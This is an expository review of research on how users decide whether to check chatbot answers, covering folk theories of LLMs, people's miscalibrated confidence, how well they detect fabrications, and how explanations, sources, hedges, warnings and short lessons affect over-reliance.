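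Nine participants said they didn't trust LLMs, but they used them anyway. The clearest link between a folk theory and checking came from a postdoc in artificial intelligence, who said she checked so as not to adopt a "random word that has been concatenated based on some stats". She checked because she held the prediction view, but this is one remark by a specialist.

Thinking aloud captures only the decisions people notice themselves making. Visani Scozzi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe most quick decisions not to check, and those decisions matter most for over-reliance.

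Blanchard and colleagues reviewed research relevant to chatbots that organisations such as airlines or employers provide. They distinguish two reasons a user might doubt an answer. The answer itself may seem wrong, for example because it contradicts itself, or it may belong to a category, such as citations, figures or policy terms, that the user knows is more error-prone or carries higher stakes. Only the second reason can lead someone to doubt a fabrication that reads perfectly well.

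Folk theories should affect checking mainly by leading users to expect errors in certain categories of content. Users who hold the retrieval view should be warier of answers about recent events, and those who think of a chatbot as a blurry JPEG should be warier of exact details. But none of the studies in the review compared checking across categories, so they don't show whether people check citations more often than definitions, or whether their theory makes any difference.

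The review also gives reasons to expect that people will do little checking in ordinary use. People seldom question whether a cooperative partner is telling the truth unless something prompts them, and someone asking an airline's chatbot about a refund is trying to get the refund rather than test the chatbot. Marketing can lower *p* further by suggesting that somebody has already vetted the answers. Blanchard and colleagues also cite a 2025 survey of knowledge workers by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, in which people with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. Under the rule, confidence in AI could lower *p*, and confidence in one's own ability could raise *d*.

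### Fluent, long and confident answers

A chatbot's wording rarely shows how uncertain the model was. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap between the model's confidence, taken from its internal probabilities, and people's estimates of the chance that its answer was right. Participants saw only the question and the model's explanation of its answer. The 301 participants judged either GPT-3.5's or PaLM 2's answers to exam questions, or answers to trivia questions by a version of GPT-4o. All three models are now old.

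One of the two measures, calibration error, groups answers by how confident people were and compares the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right. If people are 90% confident in a group of answers but only 60% are right, that group's error is 30 points. With GPT-3.5, people's average error was about 29 points, mostly because they overestimated the model. The models' own confidence was much closer to their accuracy.

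GPT-3.5 got 45% of the selected questions wrong. Someone who overrated it by 29 points would put *p*, the chance of an error, at 16%, which still justifies looking up a train when a mistake would lose them an hour. If a mistake would lose them only ten minutes, the threshold is 25%, and the same person would skip a worthwhile check. Overconfidence is therefore most likely to stop people from making worthwhile checks when the stakes are modest.

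The other measure, AUC, is the chance that someone gives more confidence to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5. Participants scored 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' own confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78. Telling right answers from wrong ones is a harder problem than overestimation. Lowering everyone's confidence by 29 points would largely correct the overestimation, but people would still have little idea which answers to check.

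In further experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length and tone of the explanations. Long explanations were typically 64–115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24–34. The briefest were about nine words, with only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People were more confident when explanations were longer, but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones (AUC 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest). They were also more confident when explanations were worded with more certainty, although the researchers had assigned the tone regardless of the model's confidence.

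People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic judged the answers no more accurately than other people did. On the exam questions, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. None of this measured checking directly, and participants who judged trivia answers were told not to look them up. The results concern *p*, the user's belief before deciding whether to check.

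A polished result may have a similar effect in everyday use. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* compared conversations in which Claude made a finished item, such as a document or a program, with other ones. According to The Decoder, the sample was nearly 10,000 conversations from January 2026, and 12.3% of them produced such an item. In conversations with a finished item, users were more likely to clarify their goal (by 14.7 percentage points) but less likely to check facts (by 3.7 points) or point out missing context (by 5.2 points).

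The gap in fact-checking is small, and people who want a program have a different task from people who want a fact. Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* also notes that users may check outside the conversation, by running the code or showing a draft to colleagues, and these checks would not appear in conversation records.

Demanding material may also lead people to judge answers by appearance. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people evaluated answers from several chatbots over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and passed more answers that were wrong but well written. The researchers also changed the scoring method between rounds, so density may not be the only cause.

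### How well people detect fabrications

People who accept a fabrication may not sense a problem at all, rather than sensing one and ignoring it. *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) recorded the electrical brain activity of 27 people as they read text from an AI model. Their brain responses to fabricated and accurate words differed only when they recognised the fabrication, although so small a study could have missed a weak response.

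In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had experienced hallucinations, and 58% of these named poor answer quality as the main sign. Another 14% of all participants were unsure whether hallucinations had affected them. One said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected."

Professional training doesn't remove the problem. In *Integrating AI into clinical education*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested 142 trainee general practitioners on flawed output from ChatGPT-4o. The output included right answers with faulty explanations, wrong answers with explanations that contradicted the facts, and wrong answers with correct explanations. They concluded that trainees struggled to detect the errors, especially in clinical scenarios. Even someone who looks up the explanation can miss the last kind of error, because the explanation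 is true.

People are more likely to notice a problem when they know there is one to find, at least with images. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports a study in which only 41% of radiologists noticed AI-generated X-rays when nobody had told them to expect any. Once they knew, they told real from synthetic images with roughly 70–75% accuracy. The difference between these figures doesn't measure the benefit of a warning, because the first is a share of radiologists and the second is a share of correct judgements.

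Comparable evidence about medical text is scarce. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of 21 sources, found only five that directly studied hallucinations, the reliability of models' output or ways to improve it.

### Which checks are independent of the error

A check is useful only if it can reveal the chatbot's errors, so it must be at least partly independent of whatever caused them. The ranking below is based on how chatbots work rather than on an experiment that compared all four checks.

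| Check | Independence from the error | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a source and reading the passage | High if the user found the source, lower if the chatbot chose it | The source is outdated, or the user misreads it |
| Running code | High for calculations | The program runs correctly but answers the wrong question |
| Asking another chatbot | Partial | Both chatbots learned from the same text or found the same page |
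| Asking the same chatbot again | Low | The same model, and often the same conversation, produces the reply |

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies et al., 2026) provides a rough estimate of *d* for reading sources that the system has chosen. Forty-six physicians answered questions about skin disease, first alone and then after seeing an answer from CORA, a system that retrieves medical documents and cites them. They also judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer, regardless of whether they thought the answer was right.

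Three physicians judged the citations for each of 192 questions. The reported percentages imply that CORA answered 24 of these incorrectly, and that for 13 of the 24 a majority of the physicians found no citation that supported the answer, which gives a *d* of about 0.54. The same test would also have cast doubt on 25 of the 168 correct answers. A physician working alone might do worse than a majority of three.

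When physicians had started with the right answer and CORA disagreed, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no supporting citation, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a citation supported CORA. Checking can therefore make matters worse when it appears to confirm an error. These counts are small, and physicians who already doubted themselves may have been readier to see support in the citations. Seeing CORA's answers and citations still raised overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But CORA had selected the evidence, and physicians who checked a textbook instead might have found something it missed.

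The academic researchers most often checked a claim by opening sources, which was hard work. One searched a paper for "mind perception theory" and found nothing, then found the passage by searching for "mind perception". Other participants' searches failed because they couldn't remember the chatbot's exact wording or because the chatbot had rephrased the source. Another participant distrusted the chatbot but believed a linked research tool, where a paper was wrongly labeled a systematic review. He discarded the paper because he didn't want reviews.

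Checking a chatbot's answer by running code leaves less room for interpretation. One researcher who distrusted ChatGPT's arithmetic recalculated its worked example in a programming environment. This would catch a miscalculated value, but it wouldn't show whether ChatGPT had explained the right formula.

The value of asking a second chatbot depends on how the user asks. It can reach a different answer if given the original question, but if asked about the first chatbot's claim, it may elaborate on the error. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* describes a test with 300 medical queries, each containing one invented detail. One chatbot described "Casper-Lew Syndrome", which doesn't exist, as a rare neurological condition that causes fever, neck stiffness and headaches.

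The choice of model matters too. heise online's *Medical False Statements* reports a test in which GPT-4o, now an old model, accepted 10.6% of fabricated medical statements, while some other models accepted more than 60%. Researchers planted the errors in both tests, so the results don't show how often one chatbot repeats another's mistake. If a second chatbot repeated 70% of them, *d* would be at most 0.3, and the passenger would need to estimate *p* at more than 11% for a two-minute check to be worthwhile.

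Asking the same chatbot again made up nearly a third of the checks that the engineering students described. One academic researcher asked three times for sources on a topic with little published research. The chatbot supplied references that didn't exist and repeated the same two links, which were only partly relevant. Another researcher asked whether a paper contained a particular word and got what they needed. Asking again can work when the chatbot has access to the relevant text, but then the user can usually search the text directly.

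### What each view predicts

A few surveys have asked the same people what they know about AI and how often they check its output. *The Verification Gap* (Sajjad, Mirza and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 373 medical students and professionals in Pakistan. About 59% said they usually didn't verify AI output, and 40% had never heard that AI can fabricate references.

Ignorance of chatbot errors doesn't fully explain why users don't check. A larger share of physicians than medical students had never heard of fabricated references (51% against 41%), but a smaller share said they usually didn't verify (56% against 74%). Physicians may verify more because they have more to lose from an error, or because they know enough to be surprised by one.

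Sajjad and colleagues also asked what people would do after finding one fabricated reference in an AI-written text. They found that 54% would remove it and keep using the rest, while 27% would verify everything else first. Removing only the bad reference makes sense to someone who thinks of it as a single faulty record or an exception, but someone who thinks the chatbot composed every reference in the same way has reason to check them all. The researchers didn't ask respondents which of these views they held.

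The survey answers are also hard to reconcile. About 86% of respondents said they had verified AI information, found it wrong and changed how they used AI as a result, yet most said they didn't usually verify. The option for not verifying also mentioned saving time and effort, so some respondents may have chosen it only because they liked the convenience.

Xu, Speakman and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Student Experiences With ChatGPT*, found that US medical students in late 2024 who rated their understanding of AI as moderate or advanced had 2.3 times the odds of cross-checking ChatGPT's answers more than half the time. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 5.0. Both measures were self-reported, so students who like to appear careful may have scored high on both. A student could also feel sure of understanding AI while wrongly believing that it looks everything up.

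Users who say that AI makes mistakes may not check its answers. In *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students*, a survey in Saudi Arabia, 75% of students acknowledged that LLMs may be wrong and 72% said they wouldn't trust them blindly. These responses don't show how often the students open a source.

The predictions in the table therefore rest mainly on reasoning from each view, with support of varying strength.

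| View | Checks to expect | Errors likely to slip through | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Looking at dates and the names of linked sites; asking a second chatbot | Invented details; real pages that don't support the claim | Moderate: interviews and a court case show these habits, but no experiment ties them to the belief |
| Prediction | Looking up exact details, or giving up because everything seems doubtful | Fluent fabrications that don't contradict themselves | Weak: one video experiment measured reliance, not checking |
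| Oracle | Looking things up only when the stakes are very high | Almost any everyday error | Very weak: mostly inference |
| Mind | Asking "are you sure?"; checking more if the chatbot seems careless or dishonest | Errors on easy questions after success on hard ones | Moderate for what people expect a chatbot to get right, weak for checking |

Few studies measure belief and checking in the same people. Sajjad and colleagues and Xu and colleagues relied on self-reports in their surveys and didn't ask how people think a chatbot produces its answers. In a better test, researchers would record each person's theory, give them a chatbot with planted errors and free access to other sources, and log which sources they opened. They should ask about the theory well before the task, or afterwards, because the questions may prompt people to check. In the Pakistani survey, 46% of respondents said that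 taking part had made them more likely to verify AI output.

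## Choosing what to show beside an answer

Chatbot designers can't choose what users believe, but they can add reasons, links, hedges or a warning beside an answer, or hold the answer back until the user has tried the question. A good display leads people to reject more wrong answers, with a smaller increase in right answers rejected. Few of the displays researchers have tested clearly do this. Most make people accept more answers, both right and wrong, or fewer of both.

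### Why an answer is true, and how the model reached it

Suppose a chatbot says that a museum is shut on Mondays because the museum's timetable lists only Tuesday to Sunday. That is a reason to think the answer is true, and the user can check it against the timetable. It doesn't show how the chatbot reached the answer, as a record of its searches might, because the chatbot may have guessed first and found a good reason afterwards.

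Users often take a chatbot's explanation of an answer as an account of how it produced that answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 16 people to think aloud while using ChatGPT in June 2024. Nine took its replies to describe, at least roughly, how it had reached its answers. Step-by-step working in maths answers convinced some of them, and links convinced others. Three participants who knew a lot about LLMs firmly disagreed, and one said ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

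In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked participants to judge a model's answers to exam problems and say whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. Participants said yes for only 56.5% of the explanations that consisted of text the model had generated before answering. They said yes for 83% of the justifications that a different model had written afterwards, even though these couldn't have recorded the first model's process.

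### A supporting explanation

A supporting explanation gives the user something to evaluate, but it may not expose a bad answer, because a language model can also write fluent reasons for a wrong one.

In the think-aloud study, each participant used ChatGPT to answer a general question, a health or legal question and a maths problem, without searching the web themselves. Across the 48 tasks, participants agreed with ChatGPT's first answer in 33 of the 34 where it was right and nine of the 13 where it was wrong. Kim and colleagues then suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why it might be wrong. Participants kept the same answer in 44 of 47 tasks, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in eight.

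Participants said that explanations, contradictions and sources affected how much they relied on ChatGPT, so the researchers studied all three in a larger experiment. In August 2024, 308 American adults each answered eight difficult two-option questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with a prepared answer from an invented chatbot called Theta, and half of the answers were wrong. An answer could come with a one-paragraph explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links but not run their own searches.

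| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without an explanation or sources, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation raised acceptance of both. It also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. After a right answer with no explanation or sources, 71% wrote one, compared with 28% when there was an explanation. Participants rated Theta's justifications for wrong answers about as highly as those for right ones (5.51 and 5.52 out of seven), so the justifications were unlikely to help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

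A wrong explanation can leave people less accurate than no explanation. In an older experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 people judge claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Some saw only the claim, and others also read an explanation by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. When ChatGPT's verdict was wrong, people who read its explanation judged 35% of the claims correctly, against 49% for those who saw only the claim. When its verdict was right, the figures were 87% and 61%.

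ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims, so its readers still did better overall (74% against 59%). Anyone who looked only at the average would conclude that the explanations worked. The figures are rough because each group had just 16 people.

### Sources

Sources let users check an answer against something outside it. In the Theta experiment, when answers came without an explanation, sources raised acceptance of right answers by about six percentage points and cut acceptance of wrong ones by ten. This was the best result for any display in the experiment.

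Most of the benefit seems to have come from the minority who opened the links. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, participants got 19.5% of questions right if it gave no sources, 24.2% if it gave sources that they didn't open, and 37.0% if they opened at least one. People who open links may be more careful in general, which could explain part of the difference. Opening links also roughly doubled the time spent on a question, and those who did still accepted 63% of the wrong answers.

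In the think-aloud study, sources sometimes helped participants correct ChatGPT's errors. Participants gave a correct answer after ChatGPT had given a wrong one 11 times, and in seven of those cases they had checked a source. One participant accepted ChatGPT's figure for how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled at every square, until they learned from a source that ChatGPT had the board's size wrong.

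An explanation can undo much of the benefit of showing sources. When Kim and colleagues added one to the sources, acceptance of wrong answers rose from 68.2% to 76.9%. People may feel less need to open a link after reading a convincing explanation. They did click less often, but the drop was small enough to be due to chance.

The links in the experiment were all real and relevant, and mostly accurate. The links chatbots give in everyday use will probably help less, since the pages often don't support the claims they are cited for. Several participants also said they trusted Theta more simply because it gave sources.

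A designer could instead show the relevant passage, so that users don't have to click. Si and colleagues gave one group ten Wikipedia passages and no verdict from ChatGPT. On the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, this group scored 54%, compared with 35% for people who read its explanation. But they took 2.5 minutes per claim instead of one. A shorter extract would save time but might omit the evidence readers need.

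### Visible contradictions

A reader who doesn't know the subject can still catch an error if the explanation contradicts itself. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers did. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Those figures put Brazil's share at just under half.

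People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. They accepted about 73% of wrong answers without an explanation, so a contradiction did little more than cancel the explanation's persuasive effect. The researchers didn't plant the contradictions, which appeared in explanations for only three questions, and those questions may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

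In this experiment, explanations contradicted themselves only when the answer was wrong. Contradictions didn't improve accuracy when Chen and colleagues spread them evenly across right and wrong answers. Real chatbots probably fall between these two cases, contradicting themselves more often when they are wrong but sometimes when they are right.

When participants in the study by Si and colleagues rejected a wrong explanation, they gave its self-contradiction as the reason about 41% of the time. In one case, ChatGPT said it was false that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then said that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx.

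Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions. This seems worth trying, but if users took the absence of highlighting as approval, it could make a consistent fabrication look safer.

### Arguments for and against

A chatbot can also argue both sides and leave the user to weigh them. Si and colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain why each claim was true and, separately, why it was false. On claims where ChatGPT's ordinary explanation was wrong, people who saw both arguments scored 56%, compared with 35% for those who saw the ordinary explanation. Where the ordinary explanation was right, they scored 73%, compared with 87%, because ChatGPT could make a decent case for a falsehood. For example, the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked fifth for career wins, but ChatGPT supported a claim that he ranked third by repeating that he did.

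The two-sided version gains 21 points when the chatbot is wrong and loses 14 when it is right. It helps overall only if the chatbot is wrong more than 40% of the time, but ChatGPT was wrong 22% of the time.

Palod and colleagues tested the idea again with newer models. They recruited people who had finished high school but would struggle with problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam, and paid them 25 cents for each correct judgement. Each of the 125 participants saw eight answers by DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, shown with one of five displays.

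| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Justification | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |

The arguments for and against did best at helping people reject wrong answers, and they also raised acceptance of right ones. They gave the lowest rate of what the researchers call false trust:

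false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted.

The rate was 40.9% with both arguments shown beside the answer and 47.3% with nothing beside it. It depends on how often the chatbot errs, so it would be far lower for an accurate chatbot, whatever was shown.

Palod and colleagues' figures don't quite support their conclusion that only the two-sided display helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Summaries also led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, though the changes were smaller, and full traces led people to accept many more right answers and no more wrong ones. The paper reports no significance tests for its main results, and each percentage rests on about 100 judgements by 25 people, so the fall from 54.2% to 46.9% could easily be chance.

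### Displayed reasoning

Some products show users the reasoning trace that a model writes before it answers. According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic instead show what appears to be a summary, so the summary row in the paper's results is probably closest to what most people see.

Full traces tied with the two-sided display for the most correct judgements overall (60.4%). But people judged answers less accurately when they found the trace helpful. In those cases they accepted 87% of answers, and 56% of their judgements were correct. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted 36% of answers, and 67% of their judgements were correct.

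The layout of the reasoning matters too. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six ways of presenting GPT-5's reasoning to 50 people, including a bare answer, plain step-by-step reasoning, a plan followed by its execution, and a problem split into smaller ones. The researchers put one error, such as a wrong sum or a false premise, in some of the traces and asked people to find it.

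Participants preferred the plans and the split problems, but they were better at finding errors when shown plain steps. With the formats they preferred, they more often flagged correct reasoning as wrong, and those who trusted these formats often had little wish to verify them. Choosing a layout by asking users which they liked best would therefore have led a designer to the wrong one. The result applies mainly to arithmetic and logic, because the researchers could plant errors in only two of the six formats for factual questions.

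*Critical or Compliant?* (2025), which also tested flawed reasoning, found that people detected fewer errors if they agreed with a model and trusted it more. Causation could run either way, since someone who misses an error has no reason to lose trust. Readers were also poor at noticing missing steps, perhaps because they filled the gaps themselves.

### Expressed uncertainty

A hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" takes almost no time to read. In principle, it could convey the model's uncertainty, which a confident tone hides.

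Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the web. Three groups also saw answers the researchers had obtained from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of which were wrong. Half of the answers shown to one of these groups began with a first-person hedge, and half of those shown to another began with an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but".

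| Group | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| AI answers, no hedges | 63.9% |
| AI answers, impersonal hedges | 67.9% |
| AI answers, first-person hedges | 72.8% |
| No AI answers | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference, and people with no AI still did best. That last result is weak evidence about accurate chatbots, because this one was wrong half the time.

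The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was wrong. Hedges seem to have worked by prompting people to look things up. Participants ran their own search for 34% of the answers with a first-person hedge and 23% of those without. Hedges are therefore likely to help less when users have no time or means to check.

A first-person hedge also lowered people's accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right, while raising it from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong. These estimates come from an exploratory analysis, but if they held for a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, hedging at random would lower people's accuracy by about two points. Hedges need to appear mostly on wrong answers to be worth having.

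It is hard to make a model's wording match its accuracy. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues found that models rarely hedged even when they were wrong. When the researchers prompted models to state their confidence, an average of 47% of the confident answers were wrong. Users relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". Newer models may match their wording to their accuracy better, but a designer should measure this before relying on it.

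An answer without a hedge may also look more certain than it should. One participant in the medical study wrote, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time."

The same study is one of the few that collected users' explanations of a display. Of the 186 people who saw hedges, 102 thought the system couldn't answer the question, for instance because it had found nothing or had found conflicting information. Many of these explanations fit the retrieval view, and they were reasonable for a product that searches the web. First-person wording led more people to blame the AI's own limits (21%, compared with 7% for impersonal wording). A few suspected that the hedge was meant to avoid liability or make the AI seem human, and neither explanation gives users a reason to check the answer.

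Highlighting is a visual alternative to hedging. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* compared it with a disclaimer and with advice that left out the final answer. About 400 people answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The table covers the logic questions on which that advice differed from their first answer.

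| Display | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

The highlighting marked words that the model had given a low probability, in stronger red below about 37% and in pink below about 61%. It reduced switching to wrong advice. Switching to right advice fell by almost as much, though that fall could be due to chance. A word's probability is a poor guide to whether a claim is true. "Large" may get a low probability only because "big" would have fit equally well, and readers can't tell that from uncertainty about a date.

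### Warnings

A general warning tells people that the chatbot makes mistakes but not where. The warning can help only if it makes people read or check more carefully.

The disclaimer in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* told people to verify the advice and adapt it to their problem. It was the only one of the three displays that significantly improved the ratio of good switches to bad ones on the logic questions (p = 0.04), and none of them did so on the jars. With three displays tested on two tasks, that one result may be due to chance, particularly since there were only two logic questions. No display significantly changed people's final performance on either task.

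Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, tested a warning about fabrications. Each of 419 people rated the accuracy of 18 answers from one to five. A third of the answers were genuine, a third contained a minor fabrication and a third a major one. Half of the participants saw, with every answer, a warning that it might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts.

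| Answer | Average rating, no warning | Average rating, warning |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Minor fabrication | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Major fabrication | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered ratings of fabrications without changing ratings of genuine answers, as a designer would want. But the effects were small, and smallest where people most needed help. Even with the warning, minor fabrications scored above the midpoint of the scale.

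Even the minor errors in Nahar and colleagues' study weren't very subtle. One answer said that the sun looks pale violet from space, and another, with a major error, called the sun's colour a "closely guarded secret" before settling on neon green. The warning may have prompted people to notice such oddities, but an invented citation that looks ordinary would have none to notice. The study also measured ratings rather than reliance, and two-thirds of the answers it used were false.

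These were all short sessions. A warning that never changes may stop working once people have seen it many times, and *To Rely or Not to Rely?* acknowledges this risk for its own disclaimer.

### Steps that make users think first

Designers can also make it harder to accept an answer without thinking, by adding a delay, asking users for their own answer first or leaving out the chatbot's conclusion. Earlier research on other kinds of AI advice found that these steps can reduce over-reliance.

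Leaving out the conclusion was the only approach that *To Rely or Not to Rely?* compared with plain advice. On the logic questions, GPT-4o argued for an option without naming it. On the jar estimates, it gave the steps and left the last calculation to the user. The share of people who moved at all towards bad advice on the jar estimates fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who moved towards good advice also fell, from 91% to 67%. People seem to have skipped the calculation and kept their own guess. Those who did use the advice took much longer.

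Everyone in the experiment had to answer alone first, including the people who got plain advice, so it can't show whether doing so helps. It does show that answering first isn't enough, because people still switched to wrong advice more than half the time. On the logic questions, they also gained more confidence from wrong decisions about the advice than from right ones.

People who want a museum's opening hours won't put up with much of this. Asking for a first attempt makes more sense for a student doing homework, who should be thinking anyway, or for a doctor who has already examined the patient.

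### A guide to choosing

The choice of what to show beside an answer should depend first on the chatbot's accuracy and then on the user's folk theory. The Theta results can be reweighted for a more accurate chatbot, but this assumes that people would still accept the same share of right answers and the same share of wrong ones, which is doubtful.

| Shown with the answer | User accuracy if the chatbot is right 50% of the time | User accuracy if it is right 90% of the time |
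|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Showing sources alone works best for the poor chatbot, and showing sources with an explanation works best for the good one. The two displays work equally well when the chatbot is right about 57% of the time. If accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one, sources alone can be the better choice even for a good chatbot. None of the displays matches the 90% accuracy that users would reach with the good chatbot by accepting every answer.

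No experiment cited here assigned displays based on people's beliefs about why chatbots err, so every pairing of a belief with a display in the table below is an inference. The last column gives the evidence for each display on its own.

| View | Task | Display to try first | Why it might suit the view (inference) | Evidence for the display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Looking up a fact | Short answer with the supporting passage and a dated link | These users already look at sources, and the passage shows them more than the site's name | Moderate for links and for full passages; none for short extracts |
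| Prediction | Arithmetic or logic | Plain numbered steps | They doubt everything, and steps show them where to look | One study of 50 people |
| Oracle | A decision with no single right answer | Arguments for and against | There is no verdict to defer to | Two small studies, both on questions with right answers |
| Mind | A factual question they can look up | First-person hedge on doubtful answers, with a link | They may respond to a hedge as they would to a hesitant colleague | One good experiment, with hedges placed at random |

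The mind view needs the most care. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as an honest colleague may trust it more for admitting doubt, and then trust its unhedged answers too much. A general warning for people with the oracle view takes little effort to add, but they could easily dismiss it as a formality.

Suppose a housing charity is building a chatbot for tenants, and its interviews suggest that most tenants think the chatbot looks up the law. For a question about notice periods, the chatbot could answer in one sentence, followed by the relevant lines of the official guidance, their date and a link. Tenants could click a button for a longer explanation. For a question such as "Should I move out?", the chatbot could give the case for staying and for leaving. Before launch, the charity should plant a few errors, such as giving a Scottish tenant the English rule, and count how many tenants catch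 them with each display. It should also count how many correct answers tenants reject.

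## Teaching users before they start

A course can prepare people for a chatbot's errors before they encounter any, and it still applies when they switch to another product, unlike a link or a warning beside an answer. It can teach how a chatbot works, where it fails and how to check what it writes. Each topic should change a different behaviour.

| What the course teaches | Example | What users should do differently |
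|---|---|---|
| How it works | A chatbot composes its answer, and may or may not search first | Stop taking exact details or a repeated answer as proof |
| Where it fails | It often invents references on narrow subjects | Check those answers, and spend less time on safer ones |
| How to check | Find the sentence in the source that supports the claim | Catch more of the errors in the answers they check |

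Most courses mix the three, so it is hard to tell which part had an effect. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) came closest to separating how chatbots work from where they fail. One group of the 500 American participants saw only the usual disclaimer that AI can make mistakes. The others read cards about the risks of LLMs, each with an example of a bad answer to a health question, and about half of them also read cards explaining which features of LLMs cause those risks. Everyone then looked at five ChatGPT conversations about health.

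The risk cards lowered trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale (d = −0.45, where *d* is the difference in standard deviations). Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks. Adding the explanations made no significant difference, although a small effect is possible (p = 0.07). Neither kind of card made people more confident about deciding when to rely on AI. The study didn't test how well they made that decision, because nobody had to accept or reject an answer.

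### Lessons that didn't reduce over-reliance

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested a short text on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Everyone read an introduction to ChatGPT's uses. About half also read about next-word prediction, writing prompts, typical errors and ways to check, and spent about four minutes reading in total. The students then worked on eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of a solution by GPT-4o. Half of the solutions were wrong.

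| | Introduction only | Full lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Right answers rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |

Only the increase in rejected correct answers was statistically significant. Across both rows, students who read the full lesson made the right decision about ChatGPT's answer 57% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the others.

The study was too small to show that such a lesson has no effect on over-reliance. Its figures are compatible with anything from a 27-point fall to a 13-point rise. Puppart and Aru excluded five students who had rushed through the full lesson, which may have made the lesson look more effective than it was.

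The test gave students little chance to use what they had learned. The text warned that ChatGPT makes mistakes in maths and logic, but all eight puzzles involved maths and logic, so the warning applied equally to the right and wrong solutions. It also advised asking ChatGPT again and looking facts up, neither of which helps much with a screenshot of a puzzle. Students who had doubts could only reject the answer and solve the puzzle themselves. When they rejected a wrong answer, they found the right one in only 22 of 69 cases. Students who rejected a right answer were bound to be wrong, because the researchers had removed ChatGPT's answer from the options.

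Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which short texts did reduce over-reliance. In one, Chiang and Yin (2021) warned people that a model performed worse on unfamiliar data. A warning like that distinguishes some cases from others, whereas a warning about maths applies to every question in a maths test.

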